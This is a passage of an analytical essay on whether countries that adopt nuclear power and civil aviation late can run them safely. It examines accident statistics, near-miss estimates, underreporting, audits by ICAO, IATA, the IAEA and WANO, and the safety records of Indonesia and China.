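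Vendors now quote much lower accident rates, which they calculate by listing the ways a reactor could fail and multiplying the probabilities of the component failures each would require. According to Raju, officials of India's nuclear operator gave a rate of one in ten million per year for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. He compared this with the record of 15,247 reactor-years, which contains six accidents even when Fukushima is counted as one, a choice that favors the industry. Starting from the assumption that every accident rate was equally plausible and updating on that record, he calculated a probability of about 4 in 10²⁴ that the true rate was one in ten million or lower.

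Raju found that the low estimates of accident frequency remained inconsistent with the accident record even if safety standards varied between regions or improved exponentially over time. By the same count, the observed rate is about 4,000 times the Kudankulam figure, so regions would have to differ enormously to explain the gap. The accidents also happened in the United States, France, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, which leaves no large region with a clean record to which the low figure could apply.

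Raju's argument is weaker against more modest claims. Budnitz and his co-authors estimate that a well-run plant has a risk of a few in 100,000 per year. That could be true of today's plants if the industry has learned enough to make them much safer than those of the 1970s.

### Whether accidents become rarer with experience

Core melts are too rare to show a trend, so Rose and Sweeting used two lists that included lesser accidents. One, from the Guardian, had 16 events in power production rated INES level 2 or above. The other, by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, had 99 events that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. For each list, they tested whether accidents per reactor-year fell as the world's cumulative reactor-years rose.

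The Guardian's list shows no significant learning (p = 0.78). In Sovacool's list, the yearly chance of an accident at a reactor fell from 0.010 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, while the world's experience grew more than 150-fold. That corresponds to a b of about 0.18 in the learning-curve formula introduced earlier, so doubling experience lowers the accident rate by only 12%. The invented example assumed a b of 0.5. If the real curve is this flat, a latecomer benefits less from other countries' experience than in the example, but its own inexperience also matters less.

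*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) used a larger dataset than Sovacool's earlier work and found a sharper change. The dataset covers 216 events from 1952 to 2014 across the whole nuclear industry, including fuel plants and waste stores. The paper measures severity in dollars, with a sum added for each death, and analyses the 104 events that cost at least $20 million. The annual number of these events per reactor fell markedly after Chernobyl and then stayed at about 0.003, but the cost of the worst events did not fall. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84% of the damage in the dataset, and the paper estimates a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

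A sudden drop after Chernobyl suggests that the industry learned more from one disaster than from years of routine operation. That would favor latecomers, because lessons from a famous accident are easier to pass on than control-room habits, and a country that started in the 1990s could adopt them from its first day. However, both studies treat the world's reactors as one group, so we cannot tell from them whether latecomers adopted these lessons.

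### What a clean record proves

By 2020 China had accumulated 407 reactor-years without a core melt. At the historical average rate of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, we would expect 407 ÷ 3,704, or 0.11, core melts in that time, and the chance of none would be e^(−0.11), or 90%. So even if China's reactors were as dangerous as the historical average, the country would very probably have had no core melts. The ends of Rose and Sweeting's interval for the rate give chances of 75% and 97%.

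China has had no core melt, but its record is too short to rule out a rate well above the world average. When no core melt has occurred in n reactor-years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. For China that limit is one core melt per 136 reactor-years, or 27 times the world average. To show with the same confidence that its reactors are safer than average, China would need about 11,100 reactor-years without a core melt, which would take more than 150 years with its present 64 reactors.

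Pooling the latecomers provides more data, but still not enough. The group includes every country whose first power reactor started after 1970, from Pakistan and Argentina to South Korea and China, except the former Soviet republics. These countries had accumulated about 1,650 reactor-years by the end of 2011, according to Rose and Sweeting's appendix. By a rough count of the reactors in service since then, they had added about 1,500 more by the end of 2025, over a third of them in China.

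| | Reactor-years | Expected core melts at 1 in 3,704 | Chance of none | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China to 2020 | 407 | 0.11 | 90% | 1 in 136 |
| All later entrants to 2025 | about 3,150 | 0.85 | 43% | 1 in 1,050 |

None of these countries has had a core melt by Rose and Sweeting's definition, so latecomers as a group are unlikely to be more than about 3.5 times as dangerous as the historical average. This does not show that they are safer than average, because a group with the average accident rate would have had a 43% chance of no core melts. The group also includes Czechoslovakia, so the latecomers have one accident if Bohunice A1 is counted.

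The historical average is also an easy standard for latecomers to beat, since it includes the dangerous early decades, when they operated few reactors. A same-year comparison should use the recent rate. Since 1990 the world has had one core-melt accident, Fukushima, in roughly 15,000 reactor-years. At that rate, latecomers would have had about an 80% chance of achieving their clean record.

### Near misses

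Near misses also help estimate the risk of accidents. The tsunami that caused the Fukushima disaster also flooded Fukushima Daini, a sister plant about 10 km away, but one external power line survived and the operators kept all four reactors under control. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) compares regions using such events, called precursors. For each one, an analyst estimates the probability that the core would have melted, given what had already gone wrong. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by reactor-years gives an estimated core-damage rate. For example, ten near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1% chance of a core melt, would imply one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years.

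| Region | Reactor-years | Estimated core damage per 10,000 reactor-years | Added by the major accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, whole history | 4,300 | 2.5 | 2.3 (Three Mile Island) |
| United States since 1980 | 3,440 | 0.6 | none |
| North and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1.1 | none |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 1.4 | 12.1 (the 2011 tsunami) |
| Eastern Europe with the former Soviet Union | 2,300 | 4.8 | 4.3 (Chernobyl) |

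Apart from the tsunami, Japan, South Korea and India look much like Western Europe. Eastern Europe looks about four times worse, though the authors think it has probably improved in ways that a historical average doesn't show. That group includes Russia, a pioneer, and later entrants such as Hungary and Romania. Most of them had Soviet-designed reactors, many of which later needed extensive upgrading, so the figure reflects design and oversight more than late adoption.

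The study also allows a rough comparison of countries at a similar stage of nuclear development. American regulators estimated the US rate for 1969–79 at 23 per 10,000 reactor-years. The combined rate for Japan, South Korea and India over their whole history is 13.5 including the tsunami and 1.4 excluding it. These three countries therefore appear to have had a lower rate than the United States did in its early years.

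These estimates are imprecise outside the United States, because only American regulators publish a probability for each near miss. For other countries, Wheatley and his colleagues converted INES severity levels into probabilities. The IAEA introduced the scale in 1990, and few earlier incidents have a rating, so countries with troubled early years look safer than they were. The researchers had no data for China.

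### Shutdowns and availability

Everyday performance provides many more observations than accidents do. WANO collects figures from its members on unplanned automatic shutdowns, output lost to breakdowns, radiation doses to workers and the readiness of safety equipment. It publishes averages but keeps individual plants' results confidential, so outsiders usually learn a plant's score only when its operator publicizes a good one, as Chinese operators have done. The IAEA publishes two related measures by country. Energy availability is the share of its maximum output that a reactor could produce, and unplanned capability loss is the share it lost to problems that its managers could have controlled and had not scheduled.

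Countries that adopted nuclear power early do not always achieve high reactor availability. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) reports that availability averaged 92% in the United States and 73% in France in 2009–18, although both countries were pioneers. In the early 1990s, French reactors did better than American ones, which researchers credited to France's standard designs and single national operator, because these made it easy to pass lessons from one plant to another. France has since fallen behind despite keeping both advantages. Finland, which started only in 1977, has long had some of the most reliable reactors in the world.

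Part of the American improvement came from faster refuelling. Most reactors must stop while workers replace the fuel, and the average stop in the United States fell from 80 days in 1997 to 33 in 2017. Benson also found large gains where American and Canadian reforms let plant owners profit from selling more power, but little or no gain from liberalization elsewhere. Age seems to matter less. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* shows no overall decline in output as reactors get older, though owners tend to close poor performers, which raises the average of the rest.

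Availability is a sign of safety to the extent that the same maintenance prevents both breakdowns and accidents. As American availability rose from about 60% in the 1980s to between 80% and 90% after 2000, the estimated risk of core damage fell. But availability can also be high because a reactor's owner puts off inspections. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, the company postponed one, and in 2002 workers found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. A strict regulator can also lower availability while improving safety, as in 2016, when the French authority made the national operator shut several reactors to check for weak steel.

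Unplanned shutdowns are harder to misread and, as Bizet and his colleagues noted of France, impossible to hide. But counts of them leave out anything that happens when a reactor is not running. The 2012 blackout at South Korea's Kori plant occurred during refuelling, so it caused neither a shutdown nor any loss of output. In Wheatley and colleagues' open database, about a quarter of the events relevant to core safety took place while the reactor was cold or changing power.

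### Events that go unreported

The United States is among the worst countries by number of known incidents. In the ETH Zurich team's database, North America has 55% of the events with possible core-safety relevance and 29% of the reactor-years, while Asia has 13% of the events and 19% of the reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting found that most countries' accident counts rose in proportion to their reactor-years, but the United States had 54 known accidents, more than three times the number expected from this pattern. They could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or American institutions revealed more of them.

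The second explanation probably accounts for much of the gap. US regulators have published tens of thousands of operators' reports since 1980. Wheatley and colleagues describe Germany, Switzerland, South Korea, Sweden and Finland as fairly open too, and Russia, China, Japan and India as less consistent. Openness therefore does not simply depend on how early a country started. South Korea and Finland started late, while the Soviet Union was the first to supply a grid with nuclear power and was the most secretive. When fuel failed in 1975 at Leningrad, in a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's, radiation escaped for a month and the authorities did not warn people in the area.

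India's accident rate, by contrast, was about five times the average outside the United States. Rose and Sweeting's appendix lists seven accidents there in 357 reactor-years. They concluded that only the United States departed from the pattern, but if India's underlying rate were average, the chance of seven or more accidents would be less than one in a thousand. Their sources were in English, which could inflate the Indian and American counts. But Britain and Canada also have plenty of English-language newspapers, and their counts are low, so language cannot be the whole explanation.

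The later entrants as I have grouped them above do not look bad by this measure.

In the data from the same appendix, the latecomers had four known accidents in about 1,650 reactor-years, or 2.4 per thousand, compared with 3.8 per thousand in the other countries outside the United States. The difference could easily be due to chance or a modest amount of concealment, since three more accidents would give the latecomers the higher accident rate.

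The choice of severity measure also changes the ranking. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), which used an earlier version of the cost-based dataset, found 7.4 costly events per thousand reactor-years in North America from 1980 to 2014, 4.3 in Eastern Europe, 3.5 in Asia and 2.5 in Western Europe. But cost partly reflects how strict a regulator is. The two reactors at the Cook plant in Michigan stood idle for three years over design concerns, which cost billions of dollars even though the event was only INES level 1. Using INES ratings would distort the comparison differently, because 74% of the Western European events in the dataset had a rating, compared with only 20% of the North American events.

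The gaps are largest for minor events. French operators alone report about 12,000 a year. The authorities class 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, and very few of these reach any international list. The ETH Zurich database, which *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* describes as the largest open and curated collection in the world, has since grown to 1,250 events, about a tenth of what France reports in a single year.

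A large release of radioactivity is much harder to conceal than a minor incident. Instruments at a Swedish power plant detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. We can therefore be fairly confident that no latecomer has had a disaster on that scale, but we can infer almost nothing about how well a secretive country runs its reactors from a low count of minor incidents.

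## Do audits and peer reviews make operators safer?

We can learn little from the accident record of a country that has few reactors or hides its incidents. Inspectors can learn more by visiting, and both industries have sent them for decades. They find many faults, but it is harder to show that the airlines and plants they visit have fewer accidents afterwards.

### How the programmes work

| Programme | Subject | Who sees the result | Consequence of a bad result |
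|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO audit | National aviation authority | Everyone sees the score | A plan of corrections |
| US rating | National aviation authority | Everyone | No new flights to the United States |
| EU list | Airlines, sometimes a whole country's | Everyone | A full or partial ban |
| IATA's audit (IOSA) | Airline | Everyone sees which airlines passed | No place on the register, no IATA membership |
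| IAEA mission | Nuclear plant | The plant and its government, others if the state agrees | Advice and a follow-up visit |
| WANO review | Nuclear plant or company | The company; other chief executives see the grade | Pressure and help from other operators |

ICAO audits governments. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, auditors used a list of 790 questions in 2022–24, covering eight areas from aviation law to accident investigation. A state's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, so 500 out of 750 scores 67%. The state must then correct each fault and send evidence, which ICAO checks on paper or with another visit. In serious cases ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that this means the state's oversight is insufficient, not necessarily that any particular airline is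 unsafe.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated other countries' aviation authorities since 1992, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*. The program covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or share flight codes with an American airline. FAA inspectors look at the country's laws and at the authority's funding, staff qualifications and record of resolving safety problems, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. They put the country in Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing American flights but cannot add new ones. The rating applies to the authority, not to individual airlines. Malaysia held Category 1 from 2003 until 2019, including 2014, when its national airline lost two aircraft.

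The European Union bans airlines directly. It created its list of banned airlines after several crashes by foreign airlines killed Europeans in the early 2000s. Pierobon (2016) reports that investigators found that inadequate oversight was a common factor. The European Commission decides who goes on the list, with advice from a committee and technical assessments by the EU's aviation safety agency. The European Commission (2009) said it had never banned an airline without first giving it a hearing. An airline can leave the list once its oversight has improved and stayed improved. In July 2026 the list had 154 airlines, and the EU faulted the authorities of 16 countries, according to Wood (2026).

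IATA, by contrast, keeps a public register of airlines that have passed its Operational Safety Audit, or IOSA. An airline commissions the audit, corrects the problems the auditors find, and repeats the process every couple of years to stay on the register. IATA says a newer version concentrates on the areas of greatest risk at each airline and also grades how mature its safety practices are. American and European regulators use a pass when deciding whether to approve foreign airlines' code-sharing.

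The IAEA sends teams of experts from other countries to nuclear plants for two or three weeks to watch the staff work and compare what they see with the agency's standards. Each team makes recommendations and returns later to see what the plant has done about them. The agency cannot fail a plant or close it. Separate teams review national regulators.

WANO's reviewers come mostly from other operators. Since Fukushima, they have reviewed each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two, and each company's headquarters every six years, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). After a plant review, WANO gives the plant a confidential numerical grade that ranks its safety against the rest of the world's industry. The grade goes to the chief executive, and chief executives see one another's grades in a closed session. The practice comes from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO),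 which American utilities founded after Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO's president showed the grades, utility by utility, to a room full of the people responsible for them. American operators' mutual insurer also takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums.

### Excluding the weak or helping them

IATA and WANO both try to raise standards across an industry, and both have Chinese members, but they rely on different incentives. Airlines join a certification club such as IATA to get its certificate, which is worth paying for because passengers and partner airlines cannot see how well an airline maintains its aircraft. If this explanation is right, good firms should join early, average firms should improve to get in, and the weakest should stay out and change little. Members should also look safer than non-members as soon as they join,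 before the club has had time to improve them.

In a group whose members share a reputation, such as the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), we should expect few expulsions, extra attention to the worst performers, and a shrinking gap between them and the rest. But a firm that knows the others will never expel it has less reason to change.

IATA tested the first explanation when it made its audit a condition of membership. Between 2006 and 2008, 21 airlines left, fewer than a tenth of the members. Twelve of them kept flying, and seven of those later rejoined, which required passing the audit. This is what we would expect if membership is worth some effort. The evidence is modest, because nobody knows how many of the seven would have improved anyway, and an airline can pass an audit without having fewer accidents. The other five kept carrying passengers without the audit, and IATA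 lost some of its influence over them.

WANO could not copy this policy without doing unacceptable harm. An airline that IATA excludes may lose business to its competitors, and passengers can avoid it. A reactor that WANO excluded would keep running with less help, and an accident there would still hurt every other operator. After the Fukushima accident, for example, Germany shut eight reactors that had no connection to the company that ran the Japanese plant.

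Peer pressure can also fail. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not make the necessary changes. In 1987 the federal regulator ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's leaders a scathing assessment of their management, and the top executives soon left. The closed session had evidently not embarrassed them enough to act, and change came only after a regulator used its power to close the plant. A latecomer with a weak regulator would have to rely on peer pressure alone.

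WANO does not publish its grades, so outsiders cannot check whether the worst plants have improved most. Automatic shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in INPO's first decade, but the federal regulator tightened its rules in the same years.

### Audited and unaudited airlines

According to IATA, airlines on the register of its safety audit (IOSA) had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, and other airlines had 2.55. In a fact sheet, IATA concludes from the persistent gap that global standards improve safety. The gap is too large to be chance. Audited airlines had 30 of the year's 51 accidents, and with those counts, the true accident rate of the other airlines was probably 1.5 to 4.5 times as high. But airlines that seek an audit tend to be larger and to fly more jets, which had about a quarter of the accident rate of turboprops that year. Airlines with poor maintenance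 may also never apply. These differences would produce a gap even if the audits had no effect.

The same figures can be used to compare IATA's members with other audited airlines, which IATA does not do. Its members had 21 accidents, at 0.72 per million flights, which implies about 29.2 million flights. All audited airlines made about 30.6 million. Since nearly all members have passed the audit, audited airlines outside IATA must account for the difference, about nine accidents in 1.4 million flights. That is roughly six accidents per million flights, more than twice the rate of the unaudited airlines. Nine accidents are few, and the number of flights is a small difference between two large rounded figures, so the true rate could easily be half as high. Even so, the audited group's low rate is due to IATA's members, and passing the audit did not bring the other airlines close to that rate.

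Most of these accidents killed nobody, and the pattern for deaths is less regular. In 2024 the fatality risk of IATA's members was slightly above the world average, at 0.08 per million flights against 0.06. In 2025 it was less than half the average, at 0.07 against 0.17. One or two crashes can change which figure is higher in a given year, so the five-year averages, 0.03 for members and 0.12 for the world, are a better guide.

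### Do better scores mean fewer deaths?

ICAO's scores allow a similar comparison between states. ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) reported that states with higher scores had lower accident rates, but did not give the strength of the relationship. It also showed that states with more air traffic tend to score higher, so part of the relationship could come from size, practice or wealth. Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, tried to separate these explanations. He found that fatality rates fell as compliance with ICAO's standards rose, a statistically significant result whatever the state's wealth or the size of its airline industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, used a regression suited to counts of rare events and again found that compliance was related to fatalities, as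 were national income and population.

This is better evidence than a comparison of audited and unaudited airlines, because nearly every state is audited, whether it is safe or not. It suggests that the auditors measure something that matters, but it doesn't show that auditing makes states safer. A country with honest officials and well-paid engineers would probably score well, and it would probably have few crashes even if ICAO had never audited it.

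To see whether audits change anything, we have to follow the same states over time. Among 159 states, the average score rose from 62.5% to 68.7% between 2014 and 2024. ICAO also compared each state's latest audit with its previous one. Fifty states had improved, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had got worse, by an average of 15. ICAO takes this as a sign that the programme has a positive effect. But if audits reliably led to better oversight, we would expect far fewer than four in ten states to get worse.

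States improved more at setting up oversight systems than at using them. ICAO divides oversight into eight elements. The five that concern setting up a system, such as laws, regulations and staff qualifications, rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points over the decade. The three that concern using it, which are licensing, continuing inspection and the resolution of safety problems, rose by only 3.7 points. Resolution of safety problems rose by just 2 points, to 57%. States evidently found it easier to adopt a regulation than to make an airline follow it. A latecomer therefore acquires the parts of safety it can copy from a document well before the rest.

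ICAO also reports far fewer fatal accidents after the programme began in 1999 than there would have been if the rate had stayed at its lowest level of 1975–99. But Barnett's figures show that the First World's death risk per flight had already fallen fifteenfold between the 1960s and the 1990s, before ICAO began its audits. A constant rate is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened without audits, and ICAO acknowledges that technology and other measures contributed to the improvement.

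A downgrade is a sharper test because it happens on a known date and puts one government under much more pressure than its neighbours. In January 2014, 16 of the 88 countries the FAA had assessed were in Category 2, according to CAPA's *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India’s aviation safety oversight*. A researcher could compare their accidents before and after the downgrade with those of similar countries that kept their rating. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* uses this method, called difference-in-differences, to estimate the harm to Malaysia's economy rather than the effect on accidents.

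The comparison countries are essential, because regulators tend to act after a run of crashes. Suppose a country averages two fatal crashes every five years. By chance alone, it will have four or more in about one five-year period out of seven. If the FAA downgraded it after such a period, we should expect crashes to fall by at least half in the next five years, even if nobody there did anything differently.

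### Indonesia

Indonesia came under almost every kind of outside pressure used in aviation. In September 2005 a Mandala Airlines jet crashed on take-off in Medan, one of the accidents that led to the EU's list of banned airlines. On New Year's Day 2007 an Adam Air jet fell into the sea with 102 people on board, and in March a Garuda jet ran off the runway at Yogyakarta, killing 21. The FAA moved Indonesia to Category 2 in April, and in July the EU banned all Indonesian airlines.

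No Indonesian airline was flying to Europe at the time, so the ban had little direct effect on traffic. But Garuda, the national airline, wanted to resume its Amsterdam route, and the government did not want the world to think of its airlines as dangerous. It withdrew Adam Air's licence in 2008 and passed a new aviation law in 2009. The EU readmitted Garuda and three smaller airlines that July, but did not remove the last Indonesian airlines from its list until June 2018. Indonesia's ICAO score was still only about 45% in 2014, seven years after the ban, but rose to about 80% by 2017. The FAA restored the country's Category 1 rating in 2016.

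Four and a half months later, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air jet crashed soon after leaving Jakarta, killing 62. The table counts only Indonesian airline crashes that killed more than 20 people on board, and the rates are rough because traffic statistics differ.

| Period | Deaths on board | Approximate deaths per passenger carried |
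|---|---|---|
| 2005–07, before and during the downgrade | 223 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 2008–17, ban wholly or partly in force | 241 | 1 in 3 million |
| 2018–21, restoration and after | 251 | 1 in 1 million |

Total deaths hardly changed between periods, but the periods differ in length, and Indonesian airlines carried more than three times as many passengers in 2018 as in 2007. The risk therefore fell a great deal after the ban. We would expect some of that fall after an unusually bad run, and some of it happened everywhere as airlines bought newer aircraft. The later rise is due to one crash, which was largely caused by Boeing's design. Without that crash, the last period would be the safest of the three.

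The causes of the crashes are less encouraging, because in all four cases the airline kept flying an aircraft with a fault it had not properly fixed. Adam Air's pilots were distracted by a recurring navigation fault. An Indonesia AirAsia jet crashed in December 2014, killing 162 people, after the crew mishandled a rudder-system fault that mechanics had dealt with repeatedly over the previous year. Lion Air's aircraft had shown faulty readings on earlier flights, and Sriwijaya's had a recurring problem with its automatic throttle. Continuing inspection is meant to catch this practice, and making the airline stop falls under the resolution of safety problems, the element of oversight in which states' scores have risen least. The ban appears to have pushed Indonesia into building a better authority, but a much higher score did not mean that its inspectors had changed how airlines handled recurring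 faults.

### Secret grades and public lists

The argument for keeping reviews secret is that people speak more freely. A plant manager who expects the report to reach newspapers, courts or competitors will show reviewers the best shift and the cleanest pump room. If only other operators will see it, he can admit that his staff skip a procedure and ask how others solved the problem. Operators are also more willing to lend their best people as reviewers if the purpose is to help.

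Critics reply that the public and researchers have to take the results on trust. Confidential reviews can also miss what the whole industry overlooks. Fukushima's operator belonged to WANO, whose reviews at the time concentrated on how people ran a plant rather than on whether its design could survive a large tsunami. WANO has since begun to examine how operators look after the design features that safety depends on, but Nuclear Plant Journal reports that WANO still does not evaluate the design itself.

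Publicity can push reluctant countries to improve safety. AeroSafety World (2010) reported the European Commission's view that its list of banned airlines had been "an efficient dissuasive measure", and the Commission's *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) called the list a strong incentive for other countries to improve, though in both cases the Commission was judging its own policy. In November 2009 the list covered every airline from 15 countries, and in 2026 it includes airlines because of failings by the authorities of 16 countries. Countries can work their way off the list, as Indonesia and others have since 2009, but others have taken their place.

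The African Airlines Association has long complained that the list damages the reputation of all African airlines, including good ones, and benefits their European competitors. A ban also takes revenue from airlines that need it for training and maintenance. The pattern in ICAO's scores suggests another problem, which is that a government that knows what the auditors will ask can improve its answers faster than it improves its inspections.

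ICAO has moved from confidential audits towards public ones. At first it gave full audit reports only to the state concerned. In 2006 the heads of the world's aviation authorities agreed that states should let ICAO publish their results, and that from 2008 it would name those that refused. Nearly all states consented. Publicity can shame governments because they answer to voters, airlines and foreign regulators. Secrecy seems better suited to a nuclear plant whose managers already want to improve, provided that a regulator with real powers backs the reviewers.

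Secrecy also does harm, mainly to latecomers. The IAEA keeps a database of its missions' published findings since 1991 and shares it with people in the industry on request, but WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) warns that new plants may not know about it. WANO's database is open only to members, and a company building its first reactor may not have joined yet. The guideline adds that nobody has systematically collected the lessons from reviews of new reactors before start-up, which newcomers need most.

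## China's record in reactors, airlines and chemical plants

WANO and IATA have both worked with Chinese operators for decades, so China is a good place to check whether outside reviewers can help a latecomer run a dangerous technology safely. In 2011, though, some analysts thought the country was heading for a disaster.

### The warnings of 2011

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into another that had broken down near the city of Wenzhou, killing about 40 people. Within a week, Tu and Livingston (2011) argued in *Wenzhou Crash Shows the Dangers of China's Nuclear Power Ambitions* that the nuclear industry was open to the same kind of failure. The trains and tracks were sound, but a railway official blamed a badly designed signalling system and inexperienced, undertrained staff. Three years earlier, the drivers of China's first 350 km/h train had received ten days' training, although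 a German expert had asked for two to three months.

China was acquiring reactors the same way as trains, by trading access to its market for foreign companies' technology. It had less than 11 gigawatts of nuclear capacity at the end of 2010. The official target for 2020 was 40 gigawatts, and people in the industry talked of 70, 86 or even 100. Tu (2011) added in *A Warning for China’s Nuclear Sector* that the country was running or building French, Canadian, Russian and American designs alongside its own. He thought this mix extremely dangerous because each type needs its own training and maintenance. He also saw no effective check on the industry's lobbying. Corruption was a reasonable worry too, since a court had sentenced the former head of the largest state nuclear company to life in prison for bribery the year before.

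The disaster did not happen, but China also avoided some of what the two analysts feared. The government stopped approving new plants after Fukushima, and capacity in 2020 was about 51 gigawatts, above the old target but far below the higher figures. Tu had advised the government to settle on one or two standard designs, and it eventually moved in that direction. Of the 53 reactors approved or under construction at the end of 2025, 33 were of a single Chinese design, the Hualong One, according to IT之家's *在建规模全球第一* (2026). The good record since 2011 is therefore weak evidence of how safe an expansion to 100 gigawatts by 2020 would have been.

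### Reactors

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Schmidt Sciences, which supports his research, that China's safety record prompted his project. After Chernobyl and the Bhopal gas leak, people expected industrial disasters in authoritarian states and in developing countries. China was both, yet it had a remarkable record in nuclear power and civil aviation. Ding and Li (2026) studied three Chinese industries to find out why, using interviews, Chinese-language sources and performance data. They give much of the credit to international industry associations, which Ding says act as reputation collectives and apply pressure in private.

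Ding and Li report that Chinese nuclear plants improved on WANO's performance indicators and had no event above INES level 2 up to 2020. China's National Energy Administration went further in a report that IT之家 summarised in August 2026, stating that no Chinese power reactor had had an operating event of level 2 or higher and that China had ranked first in the world on WANO's composite index for ten years running. The same passage places China's average score only "near the top", so it is unclear what the first place refers to, and WANO's confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking.

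An incident at the Taishan plant in Guangdong illustrates what a low INES rating can leave out. The public learned of the problem from a foreign broadcaster, CNN, which reported in June 2021 that the reactor's French designer had warned American officials about a build-up of radioactive gas in the cooling water. The Chinese authorities then said that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged, which they considered normal. The operator shut the reactor at the end of July and did not restart it for about a year. Nobody outside the plant was in danger, as far as is known, and damaged rods occur in other countries too.

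Core melts are harder to hide. China's fleet had run for 407 reactor-years by 2020 and has added roughly 270 since, all without a core melt. That record is still too short for the same-year comparison, but the same-stage comparison is a little more informative. At the core-damage rate that American regulators estimated for the United States in 1969–79, China would be expected to have had about 1.6 such accidents by now, and its chance of having none would be about one in five. This is mild evidence that China is not repeating America's early record, as one would hope of a country that bought later designs.

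In 1998 the operator of Qinshan 1, China's first power reactor, found damage inside it, and the reactor stood idle for 14 months. Ding and Li describe the five-year improvement plan that followed. The case fits their argument, but managers who have just lost more than a year's output have a strong reason to improve whether or not WANO is advising them.

Ding and Li also compare how often the two international bodies visited. In 2016–18 WANO carried out 29 review activities in China, and the IAEA sent three missions. Anyone who counted only visits by the IAEA, which is much better known, would miss most of the foreign involvement. The count is a weaker measure of how keen China was to be reviewed, because WANO reviews its members' plants on a regular cycle and looks at new reactors before they start, and about fifteen Chinese reactors joined the grid in those three years. It also does not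 show what changed after the reviewers left.

One of the visits that Ding and Li discuss was to Ningde, a four-reactor plant in Fujian province. Most public information about Ningde comes from its operator. Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026) describes unmanned inspection of cramped spaces and a technician whose helmet displays drawings and work orders in his field of view. The helmet has reportedly raised the efficiency of on-site work by more than 25%. Better access to procedures could well improve safety, but readers can't tell from the article whether the technician would report a colleague who skipped one. Reviewers who spend time with the staff have some chance of finding out.

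### Airlines

The improvement in aviation is larger and much better documented. Ding and Li report that incidents fell by about 85%, from 183.3 per million flight hours in 1994 to 28.4 in 2008. These are official figures, and a government can lower an incident rate by recording fewer incidents, but fatal crashes fell as well. *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* (Pasztor, 2007) cites a Boeing calculation that Chinese airlines' accident rate had improved roughly tenfold since the mid-1990s.

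Chinese airlines were arguably the most dangerous in the world for much of the 1990s. Pilots flew into violent storms and entered the wrong settings into autopilots. In June 1994 a Russian-built Tupolev broke up soon after leaving Xi'an, killing all 160 people on board, and the authorities later charged five mechanics with reconnecting part of its autopilot wrongly. Barely a week after the crash, Boeing, worried about its sales, began offering hundreds of Chinese controllers and airline staff free courses in safety management and free time on its flight simulators. Boeing, and later the FAA, also helped China rewrite its aviation rules. A Boeing expert on the project recalled that the visitors never handed their hosts a finished plan, and gave them time to weigh alternatives and reach their own conclusions.

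China had its own reasons to listen. Its officials knew that a poor FAA rating could restrict Chinese flights to the United States.

Even so, crashes continued. In April 2002 an Air China Boeing 767 hit a hillside near Busan in South Korea, killing 129 people, after the captain lost sight of the runway and kept descending. Three weeks later a passenger set fire to a China Northern jet, which crashed off Dalian with 112 people on board. The government put Yang Yuanyuan, an airline pilot and the deputy head of the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), in charge of the agency. More than two dozen American companies joined a technical assistance programme. Chinese officials and managers spent three months at a time in the United States, partly with airlines and manufacturers, which is a good way to pass on tacit knowledge.

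IATA's role grew after November 2004, when a regional jet with ice on its wings crashed into a lake at Baotou seconds after take-off, killing more than 50 people. Yang let foreign investigators visit the site within hours. China then signed a cooperation agreement with IATA and became one of the first countries to let IATA's specialists audit every airline, which went well beyond the usual work of a certification club. According to IATA (2007), all nine of its members in mainland China were on its audit register by May 2007, and it was urging the CAAC to make the audit part of the regulator's own oversight.

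The pact cannot have caused most of the improvement since 1994, because ten of the fourteen years had passed before the Baotou crash. If associations made a large difference earlier, they did so through less formal contact. Boeing and the FAA, which are not industry associations, were involved from the 1990s.

The CAAC also used a threat that no foreign body could have made. According to Pasztor, it warned airlines at crucial moments that it would halt deliveries of new aircraft until they had a multiyear safety plan and took it seriously. Chinese air traffic grew by 19.5% in the first half of 2007. Most fast-growing countries accept the growth and try to maintain safety, but the Flight Safety Foundation (2007) observed that China was holding safety constant and letting growth vary.

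IATA (2015) called China's airline safety record exemplary. Barnett put the risk for 2008–17 at one passenger death in 79.6 million boardings, lower than in the First World, though that figure rests on a single fatal crash, at Yichun in 2010. Extending the period to 2022, which adds the China Eastern crash and the much lower traffic of the pandemic, raises the risk to roughly 1 in 35 million. That is still about as good as the First World's in 2008–17, and far better than most people would have predicted in 1994.

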